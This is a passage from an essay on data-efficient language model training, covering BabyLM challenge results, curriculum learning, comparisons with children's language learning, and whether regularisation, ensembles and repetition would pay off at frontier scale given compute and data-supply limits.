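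| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best baseline | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

ELC-BERT's overall lead over Llama 2 comes almost entirely from MSGS, which counts for a fifth of the total. This test trains a model on examples that fit two rules, one grammatical and one superficial (such as whether the word "the" appears), and then checks which rule it has learned. On GLUE, Llama 2 was ahead even though it was only given examples in its prompt, while ELC-BERT was trained on each task. The organisers also removed test questions containing any word that appeared fewer than twice in the smaller corpus, which excludes rare words, where more text should help most.

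The grammar result is more convincing. ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on BLiMP after training on about a 16,000th as much text, and the best entry scored only about three points below humans. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that eight models from the 2024 round had learned a variety of grammatical constructions, including some that look the same on the surface.

But ELC-BERT went through the larger corpus more than 450 times and the smaller one more than 2,000 times. In total it processed about as much text as Google's original BERT, whose corpus was some 30 times larger. Its results therefore show how much grammar can be learned from 100 million words, but it needed far more repetition than a child gets.

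### Combining masked and next-token prediction

In 2024, Charpentier and Samuel won both tracks again with GPT-BERT, which they describe in *GPT or BERT* (2024). The model alternates between ordinary next-token prediction and restoring masked words, using the same parameters for both.

The two tasks normally read their answers from different places. An autoregressive model predicts the fourth word from its output at the third, while BERT predicts a masked fourth word from its output at the fourth. GPT-BERT shifts the masked task by one position so that they match. Take the sentence "The dog chased the red ball":

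1. In next-token training, the model reads "The dog chased" and has to output "the" at the position of "chased".
2. In masked training, it reads "The dog chased (blank) red ball" and again has to output "the" at the position of "chased", but it can use "red ball" as a clue.

The finished model can write text from left to right or use the context on both sides. The organisers retrained it for ten epochs as a baseline for 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores below, which are averages over the language tests in the Strict track.

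| Share of masked training | Tested with both sides | Tested left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| 50% | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| 93.75% | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| None (GPT-2) | | 55.4 |

Half of the training can use masked text with almost no loss in left-to-right performance. The table doesn't show how much masking helps, though, because GPT-2 has an older architecture and the organisers trained it with a much lower learning rate. A GPT-BERT trained only on next-token prediction would be a fairer comparison. When Xu and colleagues added masked text to a well-regularised autoregressive model, the gain was small.

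### The rounds since 2025

No 2025 entry in the Strict track beat GPT-BERT on the language tests. The winning entry, a diffusion language model, scored 58.4. In Strict-Small, a model that more often masked the words it predicted poorly scored 58.3, one point above the best GPT-BERT baseline.

For 2026, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, give the public Strict-Small leaderboard as of 8 September. Their own model led with 42.25, averaged over nine tests. It came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that planned and ran the research itself. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists the official GPT-2 baseline at 37.38. (The tests have changed, so these scores can't be compared with those from 2025.)

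The leading models are still weak outside grammar. On GlobalPIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the ten models that Yang, Zhu and colleagues compare scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would give 37.5. They scored between 17 and 29 on a test of tracking which objects are in which box after a series of moves. That test had five possible answers in 2025, so guessing would give about 20. The organisers found in 2025 that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the attention heads needed for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens.

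The fit to human behaviour is poor too. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.12 between the order in which the 2026 GPT-2 baseline in the Strict track learned words and the order in which children do, so the model tended slightly towards the opposite order. In a journal article on the first round, the organisers conclude that models can learn robust generalisations from a human-scale corpus, but not yet by cognitively plausible means (Wilcox and colleagues, 2025).

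A word limit also no longer guarantees that a model's knowledge comes from that many words. Since 2026, participants in the two main tracks may train on text written by an approved outside model if that text counts towards the limit. In a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese, Edman and Fraser (2026, *Qwenfant*) were in first place at the time of submission, 11 points above their baseline. They had a language model summarise and translate the training text, and also used a larger model that reads single characters. As with rephrased web pages, some of the gain may come from the outside model.

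### Does it help to start with easy text?

Parents speak to small children in simple sentences, so many participants have tried curriculum learning, which orders the training text from easy to hard. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried it, ranking sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how badly a model predicted them. Most found no consistent improvement. Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in 2025, but changes to the architecture or the training task again worked best.

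Such a tally is weak evidence because the teams' models differed in many other ways. A 2023 paper, *CLIMB*, is more informative. It compared many kinds of curriculum with carefully matched baselines, and none brought a widespread improvement. Another 2023 entry, Contextualizer, kept text from the same source together during training and won a track that also allowed data other than text. Its gain may have come from augmentation rather than from the order of the text, because it also combined each chunk of text with others in 40 different ways, which worked better than 40 epochs of the same training samples.

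*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, a 2026 entry, had more success with a curriculum. The curriculum raised the score on the BLiMP supplement, which covers questions and dialogue, by 8.5 points, but slightly lowered the score on BLiMP itself. These results come from comparing two models trained on at most 100 million words.

None of these experiments shows whether order matters in much larger runs. A model that goes through its corpus ten times sees every sentence ten times whatever the order, so a curriculum could matter more in a single pass. Some kinds of ordering may also be useful on small corpora. GPT-BERT trains on short passages first and longer ones later, and a change in document order was among the improvements in the Slowrun contest.

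### Adding images

Children also see what people are talking about. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) introduced a corpus of text and captioned images, but no entry that year beat the organisers' own image-and-text models. The image-and-text track had one entry in 2025, which scored 19.9 overall, compared with 31.1 for the best baseline. The organisers then dropped the track, though participants may still use images.

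This is a narrow test of whether seeing helps. Captions took up half of the 100 million words, leaving less room for stories and conversation. Most participants also relied on image data the organisers had already processed with a fixed network, which Charpentier and colleagues say may have limited the results. The failures show that these small models made poor use of captioned pictures, but they are weak evidence about a child who watches someone pick up a cup and talk about it. Researchers are still pursuing the idea, and NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a new contest for models that learn from both language and images.

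### Are people a million times more efficient?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that models train on close to a million times as much data as a person takes in. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes 210 million words in 18 years, which he gives as about 200 million tokens. He says that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times a person's share, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. A model would need 200 trillion to reach a factor of a million. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion, about 78,000 times a person's share.

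Unlike a data efficiency multiplier, this ratio doesn't compare learners that reach the same result. The BabyLM scores show that the size of the gap depends on the skill. Llama 2 had 16,000 times as much text as ELC-BERT and was no better on BLiMP, so most of that text wasn't needed for basic grammar. For everyday physics, however, the small models' text was clearly not enough.

Models also learn far more facts than any person. Nobody knows both the case law of 50 countries and the documentation of 10,000 software libraries. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 88 billion tokens of web text filtered to match the American elementary-school curriculum. Larger models and further training improved performance on what the curriculum covered, but barely on anything more advanced. So learning a wider range of subjects does require text that covers them. But even the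 elementary-school text was 440 times Patel's figure for an entire childhood, and the experiment didn't test whether less would have been enough.

Patel's better argument concerns skills that a model learns after pretraining, when it and an educated person both start with a broad education. Developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. A LessWrong essay, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, replies that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example in its prompt. The model learns quickly this way, but its parameters don't change, so it needs the example again next time.

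### Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain

The same essay argues that people learn quickly because they start with strong expectations about the world, some of them inherited. It cites an experiment in which players took under 2 minutes to finish a simple video game, but over 20 minutes when the researchers disguised the objects in it. The experiment shows how much people rely on prior knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge is inborn.

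Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model. Its 3 billion base pairs carry two bits each, about 750 megabytes in total, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. That rules out a large store of inherited facts, but Patel accepts that the genome could encode a better learning procedure. Such a procedure could be compact, just as the rule behind convolution takes only a few lines of code. If evolution did produce one, that would explain the gap without showing that today's training methods can close it.

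Counting sensory experience narrows the gap between people and models. Patel estimates that it would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had only 100 times as much data. But in a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that people born blind are about as capable as others, even though vision makes up over 99% of sensory data by his estimate. The volume of sensory data therefore can't be the main reason people learn from so few words. Blind children still touch things, move around and talk with people, and a small amount of such experience may be very valuable.

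Conversation in particular lets children ask about what they don't understand. BabyLM tested a simple version of this in 2025 by letting models learn from a teacher model's feedback, and none beat the entries trained only on text. A language model grading short stories is a poor imitation of a parent, so we can't conclude much about social learning from this result.

The brain is also larger than any current model, with 100 to 150 trillion connections, compared with the roughly 5 trillion parameters that Patel assumes for leading models. Larger models need less text to reach the same loss, and the Chinchilla law gives a limit for this effect. At the best split of compute, the loss from limited size is β/α times the loss from limited text. An infinitely large model would have no loss from limited size, so it could reach the same total with less text by a factor of

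(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the corrected constants, this figure is about 7, and Patel gives about 10. The same calculation gives about 46 for a model trained at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, as many recent models are. That is still far below 50,000, although the law may not apply to anything like a brain.

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, but they have human brains and a world to explore, so their success doesn't prove that regularisation, ensembles or augmentation would let a transformer do the same. Kim and colleagues estimated that regularisation and ensembles reduce the data needed by only about fivefold. BabyLM gives direct evidence that a model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but even its best models learn very little about the world.

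## Would these methods pay off at the largest scale?

BabyLM participants limit their text on purpose, while developers of the largest models still have tens of trillions of tokens. The experiments with ensembles and strong weight decay used corpora at least a thousand times smaller. We can only estimate what these methods would do for a frontier model, and the estimate depends on the model's size relative to its corpus.

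### How far the experiments are from frontier models

The table lists the largest main run from several experiments, followed by three large open-weight models. The token counts for those three models include any repeats, so they may have trained on fewer unique tokens.

| Experiment or model | Parameters | Unique tokens | Parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, snapshots | 1.8 billion | 100 million | 18 |
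| Kim and colleagues, ensembles | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 7 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, diffusion | 2.3 billion | 500 million | 4.6 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, repetition | 2.2 billion | 500 million | 4.4 |
| Fang and colleagues, ten epochs | 12.6 billion | 25 billion | 0.5 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, four epochs | 8.7 billion | 44 billion | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 0.03 |
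| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 0.05 |

The Qwen3 figures come from Epoch AI. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its larger model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. The table gives the model's total parameter count instead, because Jha and colleagues found that the total matters more than the number used per token for how well a model tolerates repeated data.

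The largest savings all come from models with more parameters than unique training tokens. Such a model can memorise much of its corpus, so there is a lot of memorisation for regularisation to prevent. Frontier models still have fewer parameters than unique tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, for example, would have about 0.07 parameters per token, a hundredth of the ratio in Kim's largest runs.

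In the simplest law from Lovelace and colleagues, each repeat of the data adds 0.023 × N/U to the loss under the usual weight decay, where N/U is the number of parameters per token. That is 0.16 per repeat at seven parameters per token, but less than 0.002 at 0.07. If the law is right, a frontier developer could go through the corpus four times with almost no overfitting, and stronger weight decay would help little.

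In their more flexible law, which fitted the small runs better, the penalty grows when model and corpus get larger together, even if the ratio between them stays the same. For the illustrative model, this law predicts a penalty of about 0.14 after four epochs, 30 times the simple law's prediction. That would far outweigh the benefit of the extra passes, since limited text accounts for only about 0.03 of the loss at 15 trillion tokens under the corrected Chinchilla law. Both predictions extrapolate from models of at most 1 billion parameters, so neither deserves much trust. But they show that a low ratio of parameters to tokens doesn't guarantee that repetition is safe. In Fang's experiment, ten epochs clearly hurt a model with only half a parameter per token.

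### Do the gains persist on larger corpora?

Kim and colleagues predict that their savings will persist at any corpus size. They tested each recipe on four corpora of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and combining regularisation with ensembles gave a multiplier of at least 5 on all four. They base the prediction on their fitted curves, which have similar exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and floors (1.89 to 1.96). If these were identical, the multiplier would be the same at every corpus size.

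They also have a theoretical reason to expect different recipes to have the same minimum loss. With unlimited text and compute, any recipe that learns everything learnable should reach the same loss, the entropy of the text.

The fits are too rough to confirm this. Suppose both recipes have a floor of 1.93 and an exponent of 0.235, and we extend their curves from 200 million tokens to 15 trillion. The standard recipe then has a loss of 2.06 and the combined one 2.02. A fivefold saving in text has shrunk to a difference of 0.04, which is smaller than the spread of 0.07 among the fitted floors. The multiplier at 15 trillion tokens therefore depends almost entirely on small errors in the fit:

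| Standard recipe | Combined recipe | Multiplier at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Floor 1.93, exponent 0.235 | Floor 1.93, exponent 0.235 | 5 |
| Floor 1.93, exponent 0.24 | Floor 1.93, exponent 0.23 | 3 |
| Floor 1.93, exponent 0.23 | Floor 1.93, exponent 0.24 | 9 |
| Floor 1.89, exponent 0.235 | Floor 1.96, exponent 0.235 | below 1 |
| Floor 1.96, exponent 0.235 | Floor 1.89, exponent 0.235 | about 2,000 |

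The last two rows are extreme, and the argument about entropy makes them less plausible. But results from an eightfold range of corpus sizes can't establish what happens on a corpus nearly 10,000 times larger than the largest one tested. Kim and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

The claimed fivefold saving in text also comes from comparing training recipes at unlimited compute, so it may not hold for models of the size companies train today.

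### The compute bill

The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. At 16 epochs on 200 million tokens, the 6ND rule gives

5 × 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^8) × 16 ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 operations

A single pass through the same text with a Chinchilla-sized model of 10 million parameters takes 1.2 × 10^16 floating-point operations. The ensemble needs about 11,000 times as much compute, though the small model would be much worse. The ensemble also needs nearly 50 times as much compute as the best model from the standard recipe, which also repeats its text.

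A developer who could get more text would do better to use it. The ensemble's compute could train one model with 1.1 billion parameters on 21 billion fresh tokens, about 100 times as much text as the ensemble was trained on.

The 960-epoch run by Mandal and colleagues used even more compute. The 6ND rule gives about 10^21 operations for 1.8 billion parameters and 960 passes over 100 million tokens. The real figure is more than twice that, because the model runs each token through ten of its 30 layers five times.

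Repeating Kim's experiment on 15 trillion tokens, with the same seven parameters per token, would require five models of 105 trillion parameters each. Training them for 16 epochs would take about 7.6 × 10^29 operations, some 1,500 times the 5 × 10^26 used in the largest known run. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, it will reach that level in about four and a half years. Training just one of these models for eight epochs would take a tenth as much compute, a level the largest runs would reach in about three years.

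A developer could use less compute by training five models the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro for ten epochs each. Since only each model's 49 billion active parameters count towards the compute, this would take about 5 × 10^26 operations, the same as the largest known run. But these models would have only 0.05 parameters per token, and none of the ensemble experiments shows how much averaging helps at that ratio.

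Running the model after training also takes computation. An ensemble of five models needs five times as much as a single model for every token it generates, and Mandal and colleagues concede that this is prohibitive for many uses. Distillation avoids this, but it can require a lot of generated text. Kim's student models learned from about 50 generated tokens for every real one, and at that ratio a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need 750 trillion generated tokens. A large company might still be willing to do this once, because it would then run the distilled model for millions of users.

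### How much time would a saving buy?

Suppose the need for text doubles every year and the supply grows by 3%. A method that makes each token worth m tokens postpones the shortage by t years, where

(2/1.03)^t = m

For the multiplier of 5.17 from Kim and colleagues, t is about 2.5 years, and for the 12.9 from Mandal and colleagues it is 3.9 years. The doubling follows from the Chinchilla law if compute grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, which gives almost the same result. Epoch's more recent figure for leading language models is fivefold, which implies that the data required grows 2.24-fold a year. Training corpora have grown faster than the law requires. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 2.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI now estimates 3.7-fold.

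| Annual growth in the need for text | Multiplier 3.75 | Multiplier 5.17 | Multiplier 12.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 2.24-fold | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.4-fold | 1.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 3.7-fold | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |

The multiplier of 3.75 is for the best ensemble that Kim's group trained, so its column doesn't depend on their extrapolation to unlimited models. All the columns assume that the savings carry over to the largest corpora.

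The figures in the last column are also too high. The 12.9-fold saving is relative to a baseline trained on its text only once, whereas Epoch's forecast that demand for text will reach supply around 2028 already allows for using the same text up to five times. Adding 3.9 years to that date would therefore count part of the benefit of repetition twice. Compared with the best single model in the Slowrun contest's one-hour track, which was also trained on repeated text, the same result is a saving of about 2.1 times, or 1.1 years.

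A single improvement only delays the shortage. If the need for data doubles every year, the multiplier would have to nearly double every year to keep up. Progress in the Slowrun contest was much faster than that at first. Measured on the nanochat curve, the record's multiplier rose from about 3.9 in February 2026 to 12.1 in late April. After that, even the 960-epoch run raised it only to 12.9.

### Are the largest corpora still growing?

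The long-term growth described above seems to have stalled among developers who disclose their corpora. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in April 2025. More than a year later, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports 29 trillion for a model for programming agents. The four smaller models in *K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, used 22 trillion.

Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Epoch probably inferred this number from its estimate of the model's training compute, since dividing that estimate by six operations per token for each of the model's roughly 5 billion active parameters gives a similar number. The leading closed models may also have larger training corpora than open models.

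Even these totals overstate how much human writing the models learned from, because they include repeated and synthetic text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports about 27 trillion training tokens and, unusually, lists how many times the developers repeated each source. *K2-Horizon* mentions about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

The disclosed totals are consistent with two plausible explanations for the plateau. Developers may already be running short of text good enough to add, in which case better methods would be useful immediately. Or they may get more from using extra compute elsewhere, such as on larger models or on training after pretraining. In that case, demand for text would grow more slowly than the forecasts assume, and a fivefold saving would last longer but matter less.

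### What a lower loss can miss

The multipliers treat models with the same validation loss as equal. But the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are common words. Suppose one token in 2,000 depends on an obscure fact. A model that has learned none of these facts, and gives each correct token a probability of 0.1%, has a loss 6.9 higher on those tokens than a model that predicts them all with certainty. That raises its average loss by only 0.0035. The losses of Kim's 300-million-parameter models varied by more than that between random seeds.

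A training recipe could match the loss of a model trained on five times as much text by predicting ordinary words slightly better, without learning the facts that appear only in the extra text. Suppose web pages mention a fact once in every 75 trillion tokens on average. The chance that a corpus contains the fact is 63% at 75 trillion tokens, but only 18% at 15 trillion. If the smaller corpus lacks the fact, averaging more models trained on it won't supply it.

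Even facts in the corpus can be hard to learn if they are rare. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered factual questions more accurately when more of their pretraining documents were about the subject. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to answer such questions well.

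Newer models show the same dependence on size. *DeepSeek-V4* compares two models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on nearly the same amount of text. When allowed more computation for reasoning, the smaller model reached comparable results on reasoning tasks but did worse on tests of knowledge, which the report attributes to its size. This gives some hope for data-constrained training, since a developer who can't get more text can still train a larger model, which may learn more of the facts in the same text.

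Better text can also partly make up for a smaller model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that activates at most 16 billion parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro, and has comparable knowledge of the world. DeepSeek trained it on a more diverse corpus that also included other media, and attributes the result partly to better data selection. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new material from that of the better selection. If the new material helped, the result supports adding sources, which none of the methods for reusing a fixed corpus can do.

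### Training without new web text

Reinforcement learning gives developers another way to use compute when text is scarce. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and receives a reward if the result passes a test. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. The developer needs tasks and a way to score the answers, but not written solutions.

DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or programming, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then distills the specialists into one final model, which generates its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to each token.

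Moonshot created over 51 million sandboxes while training and testing its Kimi K3 model, according to Xu Youyang's Chinese article *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (2026). A sandbox is an isolated temporary computer in which the model can install software, change files and run tests.

However, this kind of training is a poor source of facts. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information. If each of the 51 million sandboxes had produced one such result, the results would total about 6.4 megabytes, the size of roughly 1.6 million tokens of text. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve how a model uses what it knows, but most of that knowledge has to come from text.

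### Who is betting on data efficiency?

Investors are funding data-efficient training before anyone has shown that it works at the largest scale. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that Flapping Airplanes, a research company founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026. Index Ventures and Lux Capital led the round, and Nvidia also invested. The company's valuation had quadrupled since January, although it has no product. It wants to train models with less data and computing power because its founders expect demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both data and chips. It is also developing software that gets more out of each chip, so not all of the $1 billion is for data efficiency.

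The startup Magic is focusing on compute. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretrained model on unseen code, research papers and mathematics with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. Such savings make data-efficient methods more affordable, but developers will also run short of text sooner if they use the saved compute to train on more of it.

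Among the large developers, DeepSeek seems to prefer better text to heavier reuse of the same text, judging by its remark about data selection. The *IQuest-Q1* developers tried to include as many unique tokens as possible in the first stage of pretraining. Both choices make sense while there is still fresh text to add.

The methods may pay off sooner in fields where data is already scarce. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied one recipe for repeated data to molecules, DNA and crystal structures. The resulting models matched models trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. The baselines were established recipes in each field, so these multipliers can't be compared with those for text. But the need is more immediate than it is for text. Only about two million crystal structures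 are publicly available, for example, and simulating another can take hours on a supercomputer.
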